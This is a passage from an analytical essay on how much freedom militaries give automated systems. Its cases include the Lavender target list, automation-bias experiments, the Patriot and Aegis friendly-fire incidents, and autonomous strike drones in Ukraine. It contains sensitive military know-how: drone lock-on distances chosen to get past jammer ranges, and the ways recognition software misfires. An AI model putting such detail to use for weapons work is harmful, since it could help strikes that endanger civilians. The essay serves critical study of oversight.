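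The limit on civilian deaths could still protect some of these men by accident. B. said the limit for a junior suspect was 15 in the first week and then fell to five for a time, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home. Two sources put the limit at up to 15 or 20 in the first weeks. An attack on a house with ten civilians in it would have exceeded the limit of five, whether or not the name was right. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

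These limits affect the number of civilian deaths more than the error rate does. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. If an army bombed 100 such houses, everyone inside died and 10% of the names were wrong, it would kill 90 operatives and 1,010 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent 110 of those civilian deaths if the army left the ten misidentified households alone. The other 900 civilians would die because people had decided to accept ten civilian deaths for one junior operative. Giving the software less freedom to name people would not change that decision.

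### Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

Even a real review works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this willingness by surveying roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. In China and Russia, they surveyed only urban adults.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft in partly hidden images. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

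People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The estimate for people with the most background rests on little data, since only 25 participants correctly answered both questions about how AI works.

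Changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias, because the advice was often right. Participants had correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. They were also members of the public, and their answers had no consequences for anyone.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the image. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group. The rates were 8.3% and 18.2% in a model that included only trials with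 wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested, in 8.5% of cases compared with 4.6%. This is roughly how people should behave under the matching rule, but it helps only if the description is true in the conditions where the adviser is used.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials. That figure is probably misleading, because the analysis appears to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI, which gives about 524 trials, and the analysis covers 516 of them.

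The comparison between the groups has other limits. The public took the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became widespread, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, and the difference in the raw figures rests on only 20 trials in which a cadet followed wrong advice. The cadets were also students, not experienced officers under pressure. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show whether West Point's training caused the difference.

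In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The reviewers +972 describes started with a name the software had already marked, which probably makes disagreement harder. A unit could copy the experiments by mixing unmarked people into the review and hiding the scores until analysts had reached their own conclusions. The unit would also learn how often its analysts approve people who should not be on the list.

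Low automation bias would not help if the organisation told reviewers to accept the output. Kahn and colleagues treat such an instruction as a separate problem, caused by senior leaders rather than by a reviewer's misplaced trust. According to +972's sources, officers had to treat Lavender's decisions essentially as orders. A reviewer who doubted a name but was allowed to check only the voice could follow the procedure and still let an error through.

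### The case that the tools improve accuracy

The IDF argues that its tools reduce mistakes by showing analysts more of the relevant intelligence. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that the IDF said the tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. The tools could plausibly prevent a mistake when an analyst would otherwise miss a document showing that a suspect left Hamas years ago, or that a phone has a new owner.

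B. argued that after the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel, he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar case for autonomous weapons, arguing that they do not share human anger or cognitive biases. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) replies that armies usually combine people with machines, so comparing one with the other misses the errors that arise when the two work together. Lavender, for example, may have been free of anger, but by the officers' account, people chose its training examples, its threshold and how many civilians an attack could kill.

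RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could make targeting more accurate and more transparent, because software can show how certain each identification is. For that to happen, analysts and commanders need to understand how the model reached its result. They should also seek corroboration from other sources, such as phone signals or informants, unless the certainty is close to 100%.

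A fair test would compare analysts' errors on the same cases with and without the software. The IDF's published account gives no error rate for either. Even if the software lowered the error rate, it could lead to many more errors in total by making the list longer. If analysts working alone wrongly identified 15% of suspects, a list of 50 senior commanders would include seven or eight wrong names. Software with a 10% error rate would be more accurate, but a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 wrong names.

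Defenders of the longer list can answer that Israel was fighting an organisation with tens of thousands of armed members, and that an army without such a list might have attacked less selectively. The second point depends on what the army would have done without names to attack. B. said that on days when the list ran short, the army lowered the threshold rather than wait for better evidence.

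## Air defence: Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Analysts reviewing a list of names can take twenty minutes over each one without losing the target. An air-defence crew may have only a few minutes to identify an aircraft, decide whether it is a threat and fire, so a wrong label can lead to an attack before anyone looks again. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis use radar to track aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors to them. Because time is so short, both systems can fire without waiting for a person.

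In 2003, Patriot crews mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft after relying on software that had misidentified them as missiles. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner by mistake while their Aegis system was recording accurate data about its flight.

### Choosing how much the machine may do

Crews can select how much freedom each system has. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, set the modes side by side:

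| Machine's part | Patriot mode | Aegis setting | Crew's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile |
| Labels each track | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Can concentrate on the threats |
| Picks out threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Decides whether to fire |
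| Fires at threats | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt the attack |

On the ten-level scale of automation, semi-automatic engagement is close to level 5 and automatic engagement to level 6.

An Aegis "doctrine" is a conditional rule that the crew switches on. One rule makes the system query every aircraft inside a chosen area through identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded radio signal and waits for a reply from the aircraft's transponder. Another removes tracks from the screen if they look like weather. Auto-Special fires only at threats that meet preset conditions.

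A crew can use these conditions to apply the matching rule. Suppose a ship has an enemy coast to the north and a friendly aircraft carrier to the south. The crew could let the system fire by itself at very fast, low tracks from the north, and require a person's approval for anything from the south, where friendly aircraft return to the carrier. If the carrier moves, the crew has to change the settings.

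The conditions work only if they rest on something the machine is unlikely to get wrong. If a crew lets software fire by itself at ballistic missiles but requires it to ask before firing at aircraft, the software could still fire without asking at an aircraft it has mislabelled as a ballistic missile. Location is a safer condition, because a radar rarely shows a target to the north when it is to the south.

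### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no assignment to shoot at aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. The Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

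During March and April, Patriot batteries also shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three aircrew, as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported. In a third incident, a Patriot system tracked another US fighter by mistake, and the pilot bombed the radar.

One of the two aircraft shot down had been labelled an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. The Board did not publish which was which, and its full report is classified. The crews had no orders to attack aircraft of any kind, so recognising the target as an aircraft would have been enough reason not to fire, whoever it belonged to.

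Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, and Patriot shot down two of them, or about one in 20,500. The software was hardly ever wrong by this usual measure, but the crews had very few real targets. The eleven objects in these engagements were nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% were friendly. The rarity of real targets also made most of the alarms false in the earlier example of a detector searching for launchers.

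There were also many more chances for a mistake than the 41,000 sorties suggest. Several batteries could track the same aircraft, each more than once, and the Board said there could have been millions of these observations. Even a very rare fault could therefore lead a battery to fire on an aircraft by mistake.

Working IFF should have prevented many of these mistakes, but the Board found that the version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown the same weakness for years, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. If, for illustration, IFF had failed to get an answer from 1% of friendly flights, about 410 of them would have been silent, compared with nine missiles. A silent track picked at random would then have been friendly 98% of the time. Crews could also use a track's speed, course and height, but silence alone would have been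 very little help in identifying a missile.

The crews had few other ways to check a label. The Board thought the US military was a long way from having Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships share their data and agree on which track is which, though people tend to assume they do. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that link was weak.

### Freedom designed for a different war

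According to the Board, Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. The design suited an attack in which dozens of missiles might arrive together and people could not judge each one in time. But in Iraq, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The same freedom to fire could suit a larger war but not the one in Iraq. Suppose the enemy fires 500 missiles during 5,000 friendly flights, and Patriot batteries make mistakes at the same rate per flight as in Iraq. They would shoot down a friendly aircraft in about one such war out of four. Pausing for human approval could let many missiles through, so a crew might reasonably accept the risk to friendly aircraft. The rate of mistakes might be higher than in Iraq, though, because a sky full of missiles and debris could confuse the software more often.

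An operator in Iraq had little time once a missile was on its way, even though there were few missiles. But with only one or two suspicious tracks to consider instead of fifty, the operator could use that time to check height, speed and known flight routes.

The Army had prepared its crews for the larger war. Kahn and colleagues cite official guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default. Critics said the training relied on rote drills instead of developing judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to engage early and trust the system.

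In at least some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a track that the software had misidentified. That person officially made the decision, but the approval added almost nothing because the operator accepted the label on the screen. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher who concludes that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic.

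Changing the mode is therefore not enough, because by the delegation test this kind of approval takes time and prevents very little harm. The operator needs a reason to doubt the label and independent information to check it against.

### What the Board wanted changed after 2003

The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair Mode IV, improve data sharing and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

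A corridor is a strip of sky into which a crew may not fire automatically. An aircraft in the corridor has some protection even when its transponder is dead and the software misclassifies it as a missile. But an enemy who discovers the corridor can send missiles along it.

Permanently reducing Patriot's freedom would have created a different mismatch. The Board expected future wars to be harder than the one in Iraq, with Patriot crews facing missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time. A setting cautious enough to protect pilots in a sky full of friendly aircraft could let missiles through, but a setting fast enough to stop the missiles could kill those pilots. Crews would need to use both settings at once, for different parts of the sky, and to practise switching between them.

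The plan was to replace Patriot's components by about 2015 with those of the Medium Extended Air Defense System, which would have better connections to other defences and three radars that could cover every direction. The Board thought the change would be difficult and wanted the Army to keep improving its Patriot batteries in the meantime.

These were recommendations, so they do not show how much the Army's practice changed. A fair test of any change would need many friendly aircraft. A trial in which crews fire at one missile in an empty sky tests whether they can hit missiles, but not how often they would fire at something else. Trainers could run thousands of friendly tracks through a simulator, switch off some of the transponders and count how often operators reject a wrong label.

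### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In the Vincennes case, by contrast, the machine's data was good but people misreported it. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the ship was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 a.m. local time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the plane with about 290 people on board.

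Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could compare the crew's memories with the Aegis system's tapes, but it did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

The radar picked up the airliner at a range of 47 nautical miles. About three minutes later, an operator reported an IFF signal in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The tapes show that the airliner was answering only in Mode III, which civil aircraft use. The operator had probably picked up another aircraft's signal. His equipment received signals from a set distance, which did not follow the airliner automatically, and he had left it pointing at the airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day may have carried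 the signal of a military aircraft on the ground to the ship.

The label "F-14" spread through the ship's combat information centre, the room where the crew followed the battle. One officer jumped up and said that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark, and nobody else disputed the label.

Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers first planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited because it was not emitting fighter radar signals. At about 15 miles, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending. Rogers fired when it was 10 miles away.

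The ship's records and its crew's account differ on nearly every point that mattered:

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and later memories |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode III only | Mode II, linked to an F-14 |
| Height at firing | 12,950 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed at firing | 385 knots | 445 knots |

Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner had passed through that height while climbing and did so again while falling after the missiles hit, so some of them may have remembered a real reading from the wrong moment.

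### A correct reading that nobody checked

Aegis showed the aircraft's height on small read-outs at individual consoles. The four large screens in front of the captain and his senior officers could display its position, course and speed, but not its current height. Rogers was watching the gun battle on his screen and relied on what his air-warfare adviser told him.

The adviser relied on the petty officer, who had become so agitated that he was shouting his reports. If the adviser had glanced at the read-out in front of him, he would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the report of a descent may have been pivotal.

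A medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already sure that a fighter is attacking may reject information that doesn't fit and report what they expect to be happening. This resembles Kuntz's "user bias", with the machine's output as the unexpected result.

Having more observers did not help much. Three other people supported the petty officer's report, but they may not have reached the same conclusion independently, because everyone was listening to the same crowded voice circuit and some may have repeated what they heard.

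The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also tracked the airliner. Two of them identified it as an Iranian civil flight and said they had told a superior, who did not recall being told. The captain decided that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because its path would not bring it close to his ship and partly because an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. The comparison with the Vincennes is only partial, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it.

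The Vincennes crew's recent experience was also misleading. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. These figures were a poor guide to overall air traffic because ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, but an officer who relied on them would have expected any challenged aircraft to be military. Bandar Abbas had ten civil flights scheduled for that Sunday, compared with about one F-14 patrol a day in the preceding week. Before considering other evidence, an aircraft leaving the airport was therefore more likely to be an airliner than an F-14, although the nearby fighting made a military flight more likely than usual. An operator checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

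### Would more machine freedom have saved the airliner?

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the information from his ship's system. This is a strong argument that more human control does not always make an attack safer. People identified the aircraft, assessed the threat, recommended the attack and turned the firing key, and they made the result worse at several of those steps.

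This does not mean that Aegis should have been free to fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues write that the system had identified the aircraft as civilian, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Crowe's account fits the evidence better, because the investigation found that the radar operators could not even tell a contact's size. The system had recorded a climb, a speed and a Mode III signal, but a person still had to work out what these meant.

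An automatic rule might have spared the airliner or killed everyone on board, depending on its conditions. Following the ship's procedures, an operator had already labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. If a rule had allowed the system to fire at any assumed enemy that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings, the system would also have shot the airliner down. A rule that excluded climbing aircraft with a civil IFF signal would have protected the flight, but also any attacker disguised as an airliner. The investigation noted that Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil air routes and every IFF mode.

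Crowe doubted that the wrong height was decisive in the choice to fire. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained a possible enemy, approaching a ship in combat and not answering its radio. At 13,000 feet and nine miles, it was still low enough to attack. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding, and less than 30 seconds of that came after the first report of a descent. A correct report might not have saved the flight, but it would have removed one of the main reasons to fire.

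A radar can measure whether an aircraft is climbing, but not whether its pilot means to attack. The Vincennes crew relied on people to report whether the aircraft was climbing, although Aegis was better at this, and then had to judge the pilot's intent using those people's wrong information. The matching rule would support giving the machine more freedom to report the height but no more freedom to fire. For example, software could put an arrow beside each track on the large screens to show whether it is climbing, and sound an alert when somebody enters a label that conflicts with the recorded data.

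Crowe made a similar recommendation. He wanted Aegis to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate the most important information from the rest. He also wanted senior officers to confirm any report that changed the captain's understanding of the situation just before he had to fire. Crist suggested adding measures of stress to battle simulations to see how stress affected the crew's performance.

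### How the Army and the Navy governed their systems

Kahn and colleagues use these cases to argue that an organisation's rules and training can make automation bias more or less likely, even when the equipment is much the same. The Army tended to rely on the machine, while the Navy relied more on people. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

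A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that IFF might not be working and advised getting as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. If there was no time for that, the manual told crews to assume the contact was an enemy. That instruction could be right for a ship alone in hostile waters but disastrous next to an aircraft carrier recovering its jets. It settles the uncertainty the same way in every situation, which selectable modes are supposed to avoid.

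The comparison has limits. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it can't show how that crew had trained. Patriot crews in Iraq were also defending against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to react, while the Vincennes faced what looked like a single aircraft. A few accidents can't show which policy is safer without a count of how often each crew correctly held its fire. They do show that preferring human decisions can fail just as badly as preferring automatic ones.

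### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

In a more recent case, equipment was faulty and people also made mistakes. In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and anti-ship missiles fired by Houthi forces in Yemen. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier when the Gettysburg fired a missile at each. The two men in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

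The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Several systems that could have helped them correct the mistake were unreliable or limited. The ship's IFF had repeatedly failed, its radar coverage was reduced until shortly before the shooting because a helicopter was landing, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

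Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Crew on watch aboard the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators blamed a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working.

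That belief made the missing signal seem like stronger evidence of an enemy than it was. Suppose that, before any IFF query, the odds that a contact is an enemy missile rather than a friendly aircraft are 1:10. If IFF is working and misses only one friendly aircraft in a hundred, silence multiplies those odds by 100, to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. If IFF is faulty and misses half of the friendly aircraft, silence only doubles the odds, to 1:5, or about 17%. The screen shows "unknown" in both cases, so only someone who knows the condition of the equipment can tell them apart. The sailors on duty did not know that it had failed.

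Staff at Central Command may have made a similar mistake before the Minab strike, when they took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance. In both cases, people drew a conclusion from a machine's lack of output without knowing whether the machine was doing the job.

It is less clear that automation bias caused the shooting. The captain had other information, and the investigation judged his decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes human factors: too little joint training, too little cohesion across the group, and too few people on the cruiser who challenged a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. After a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", nearly five minutes passed without a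 cease-fire order from the battle watch captain.

Some of the faults closely resemble those from Iraq 21 years earlier, when IFF performed poorly and crews could not count on having a common picture of the sky. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers. They said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shooting and had started 15 training initiatives. As part of that work, it would be useful to have a display that marks IFF as unreliable whenever it starts to fail, so that a crew could switch to a more cautious mode before the next jet returned.

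## Drones that finish an attack alone, and the limits set on such weapons

A Patriot or Aegis crew works beside its machine and can change its mode at any moment, but the pilot of an attack drone may be kilometres away, connected to it only by a radio link that the enemy is trying to cut. Ukrainian and Russian manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight towards a target that a person has picked. Some newer drones reportedly pick the target themselves.

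### From the pilot's lock to the explosion

Most drones with terminal guidance are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with manufacturers. It describes an attack with VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, roughly as follows:

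1. Before the flight, the pilot enters a code that activates the targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use it.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area while watching the video and readings of signal quality. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has left the jammed zone.
3. The pilot searches for a target, with an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen to help identify it.
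4. After confirming the target, the pilot activates the lock, and the software takes over the steering.
5. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. If it doesn't, the drone carries on alone.

A similar module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, costs about $50 to $100. One of its algorithms follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

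The pilot has to lock on to the target before the jamming starts. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. The Fourth Law's drone takes control for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), which is far enough out to cross the jammed area without a link. The Russian maker Kaysant claims the same distance for one of its drones, EurAsian Times reports. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone's video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which the lock holds after the signal is lost.

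Locking on from further away gives more protection from jamming, but the pilot must decide from a poorer view. CSIS puts the average range at which onboard software recognises targets in combat at 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. With the same camera and no zoom, a truck at 1 kilometre covers about an eleventh as many pixels as it does at 300 metres. The drone may also fly without the pilot's control for longer. At an assumed speed of 90 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres takes 20 seconds and a full kilometre takes 40. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, can operate by itself for up to 3 kilometres, which would take two minutes at that speed.

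The matching rule supports this division of work fairly well. The pilot identifies the object, and the machine only has to keep it in the centre of the picture. Software should be better at this than the pilot, because the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A truck travelling at 80 kilometres an hour moves 44 to 67 metres in that time.

An army can get around jamming without letting drones finish attacks alone. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without any radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that cable-guided drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot can watch and steer until the end of the attack, at least where the distance and terrain allow the use of a cable.

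### What the reported hit rates leave out

The published hit rates for terminal guidance are impressive, but they come mostly from people who use or sell it:

| Who flies the last stretch | Reported hit rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots of small FPV drones in general | 10–20% | CSIS, from interviews |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | CSIS, from frontline operators |
| Drones with guidance | 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews |
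| One brigade before and after using The Fourth Law's products | 20%, then 80% | The company's founder |

The founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, gave the brigade's figures as preliminary results in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is true only if the success rate without guidance is 20%. If that rate is 10%, success would be seven or eight times more likely. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the increase could be less than one and a half times, so part of the benefit comes from making up for pilots' lack of skill.

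It is also unclear which drones the percentages count. If 75 of every 100 guided drones launched hit their target, at least 75 must have got close enough to lock on. If unguided drones flying the same route reached the target area just as often but only 15 hit, at least 60 must have failed in the last stretch. That is possible where jammers surround the targets. But the 75% may leave out drones that crashed or lost contact on the way, in which case the benefit of guidance per drone launched is smaller. Cruise control also complicates the comparison, since it may get more drones through to the target area.

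A hit doesn't always destroy the target. CSIS's interviewees expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which can be enough only to disable a tank. A drone that flies accurately to the wrong vehicle also counts as a hit. If pilots misidentify one vehicle in twenty, a hundred launches will on average hit fewer than one wrong vehicle at a hit rate of 15%, and almost four at 75%. The share of hits that are wrong is the same at both rates, so the better hit rate does extra harm unless the unit launches proportionally fewer drones.

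Operators can learn to use autonomous modes in half an hour to a day, so soldiers who could never have flown an FPV drone by hand can do the job. But a new operator still has to tell a military truck from a civilian one, and the autonomous guidance doesn't help with that.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's autonomous drone.

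### When the lock fails

Simple guidance software locks onto a patch of pixels. When a target vehicle drives into shadow or behind a line of trees, the patch changes and the software can lose it. Azhnyuk says his company's newer software recognises the target rather than a patch of pixels, so it stays locked on through these interruptions.

Recognition could bring a different error. Software that tracks a patch of pixels may miss if it loses the patch, whereas software looking for "a truck" on the far side of the trees may find another truck. In a hypothetical case, a drone follows an army truck into a wood as a civilian truck enters from the opposite end, and the drone then follows the civilian truck out. The same identity swap can happen in the track step, but here there is no analyst who might notice it. One safeguard would be to make the drone break off whenever it loses sight of the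 target and then finds more than one candidate.

Bad weather can also throw these drones off course. In a Ukrainian test, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to a small attack drone, which had to find the car with its own camera. Light rain blurred the camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself. The operators never touched the controls. Over a training field, such an error only wastes time, but over a town the drone's camera would pick up things nobody had expected during those 20 minutes.

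CSIS's account of decoys is not quite consistent. It says that inflatable tanks and camouflage confuse recognition software, but also that AI can spot decoys that deceive the human eye. Both may be true of different decoys, since software trained on older inflatable tanks can miss newer ones, which is why Ukrainian engineers keep retraining it. In terminal guidance, however, the decoy usually has to fool the pilot, and the guidance then steers the drone into the decoy as designed.

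### Drones that choose their own targets

Terminal guidance gives the machine freedom within the engage step. A drone that searches an area and picks a target has freedom from find to engage, and nobody checks how it classified the target before it explodes. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* makes a similar distinction, noting that drones with machine-learning functions such as target locking still need an operator for general guidance, for example to identify the target.

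Claims that a drone has finished an attack alone go back several years. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen mentions a dispute over whether a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone did so in Libya in 2020, and a 2023 New Scientist report of a first confirmed use by Ukraine. But in early 2025, CSIS concluded that weapons able to accomplish their goals independently were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine.

The best-documented candidate since then is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It appears to navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Early examples carried a mobile-phone modem that let a pilot steer. In September 2025, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov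 reported that he had received a third captured V2U without one. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the drone now had no communication link.

The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence that the drone chose what to attack, because software that navigates by pictures could also fly to coordinates that a person had entered. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that the V2U has enough computing power to choose targets and that its behaviour in combat suggests it does so. On that basis, the report judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

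In June 2026, Beskrestnov, who also advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said both sides were in the early stages of testing AI target selection in combat (tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*). This testing includes attacks on real targets, so his description is compatible with the reports about the V2U.

Ukraine's practice seems to vary by type of drone. A Fourth Law engineer told NPR that people select the targets for the company's FPV drones. tportal reports that some of Ukraine's fixed-wing drones already use AI to help select targets, and in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says this is visible in nearly every video of long-range strikes on Russian supply routes. But according to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let its deep-strike drones choose targets, because they spend so much time over Russian cities. If these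 accounts are right, Ukraine gives drones more freedom over military supply routes and less over towns, in line with the matching rule.

### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. By their account, operators sent the drone to that filling station, and its software chose a target there in the last part of the flight. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached a tank.

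*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes an attack that was only partly autonomous. People chose the place and the kind of object to hit, and the drone chose the specific object.

There is stronger evidence than a missing antenna that software made that choice. Researchers examined unencrypted data on a recovered computing module and found pictures of the terrain and code listing the categories of object the software should recognise and attack. This shows what the software was built to do, but nobody outside the Russian military is likely to have a record of what it did in the final seconds. Nearly all the evidence also comes from one side of the war, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars.

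Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system. There may have been earlier deaths. Beskrestnov had written in 2025 that the V2U had already attacked crowds at a market, and CSIS's report on Russia also refers to civilian casualties. Those earlier attacks may only have injured people, or nobody may have collected enough evidence to document the deaths.

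The immediate failure was that the drone did not steer round a building. The deaths should not be blamed mainly on poor recognition, since nothing in the account suggests that the software mistook a person for a propane tank. Even if the drone had flown perfectly, it would have exploded among fuel tanks at a civilian filling station, because people had sent it there.

### What counts as selecting a target

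The United States regulates such weapons through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Schraagen quotes its 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack. The definition excludes a drone with terminal guidance, because the pilot has identified the target, but it covers the drone in Zaporizhzhia if the Ukrainian account is correct.

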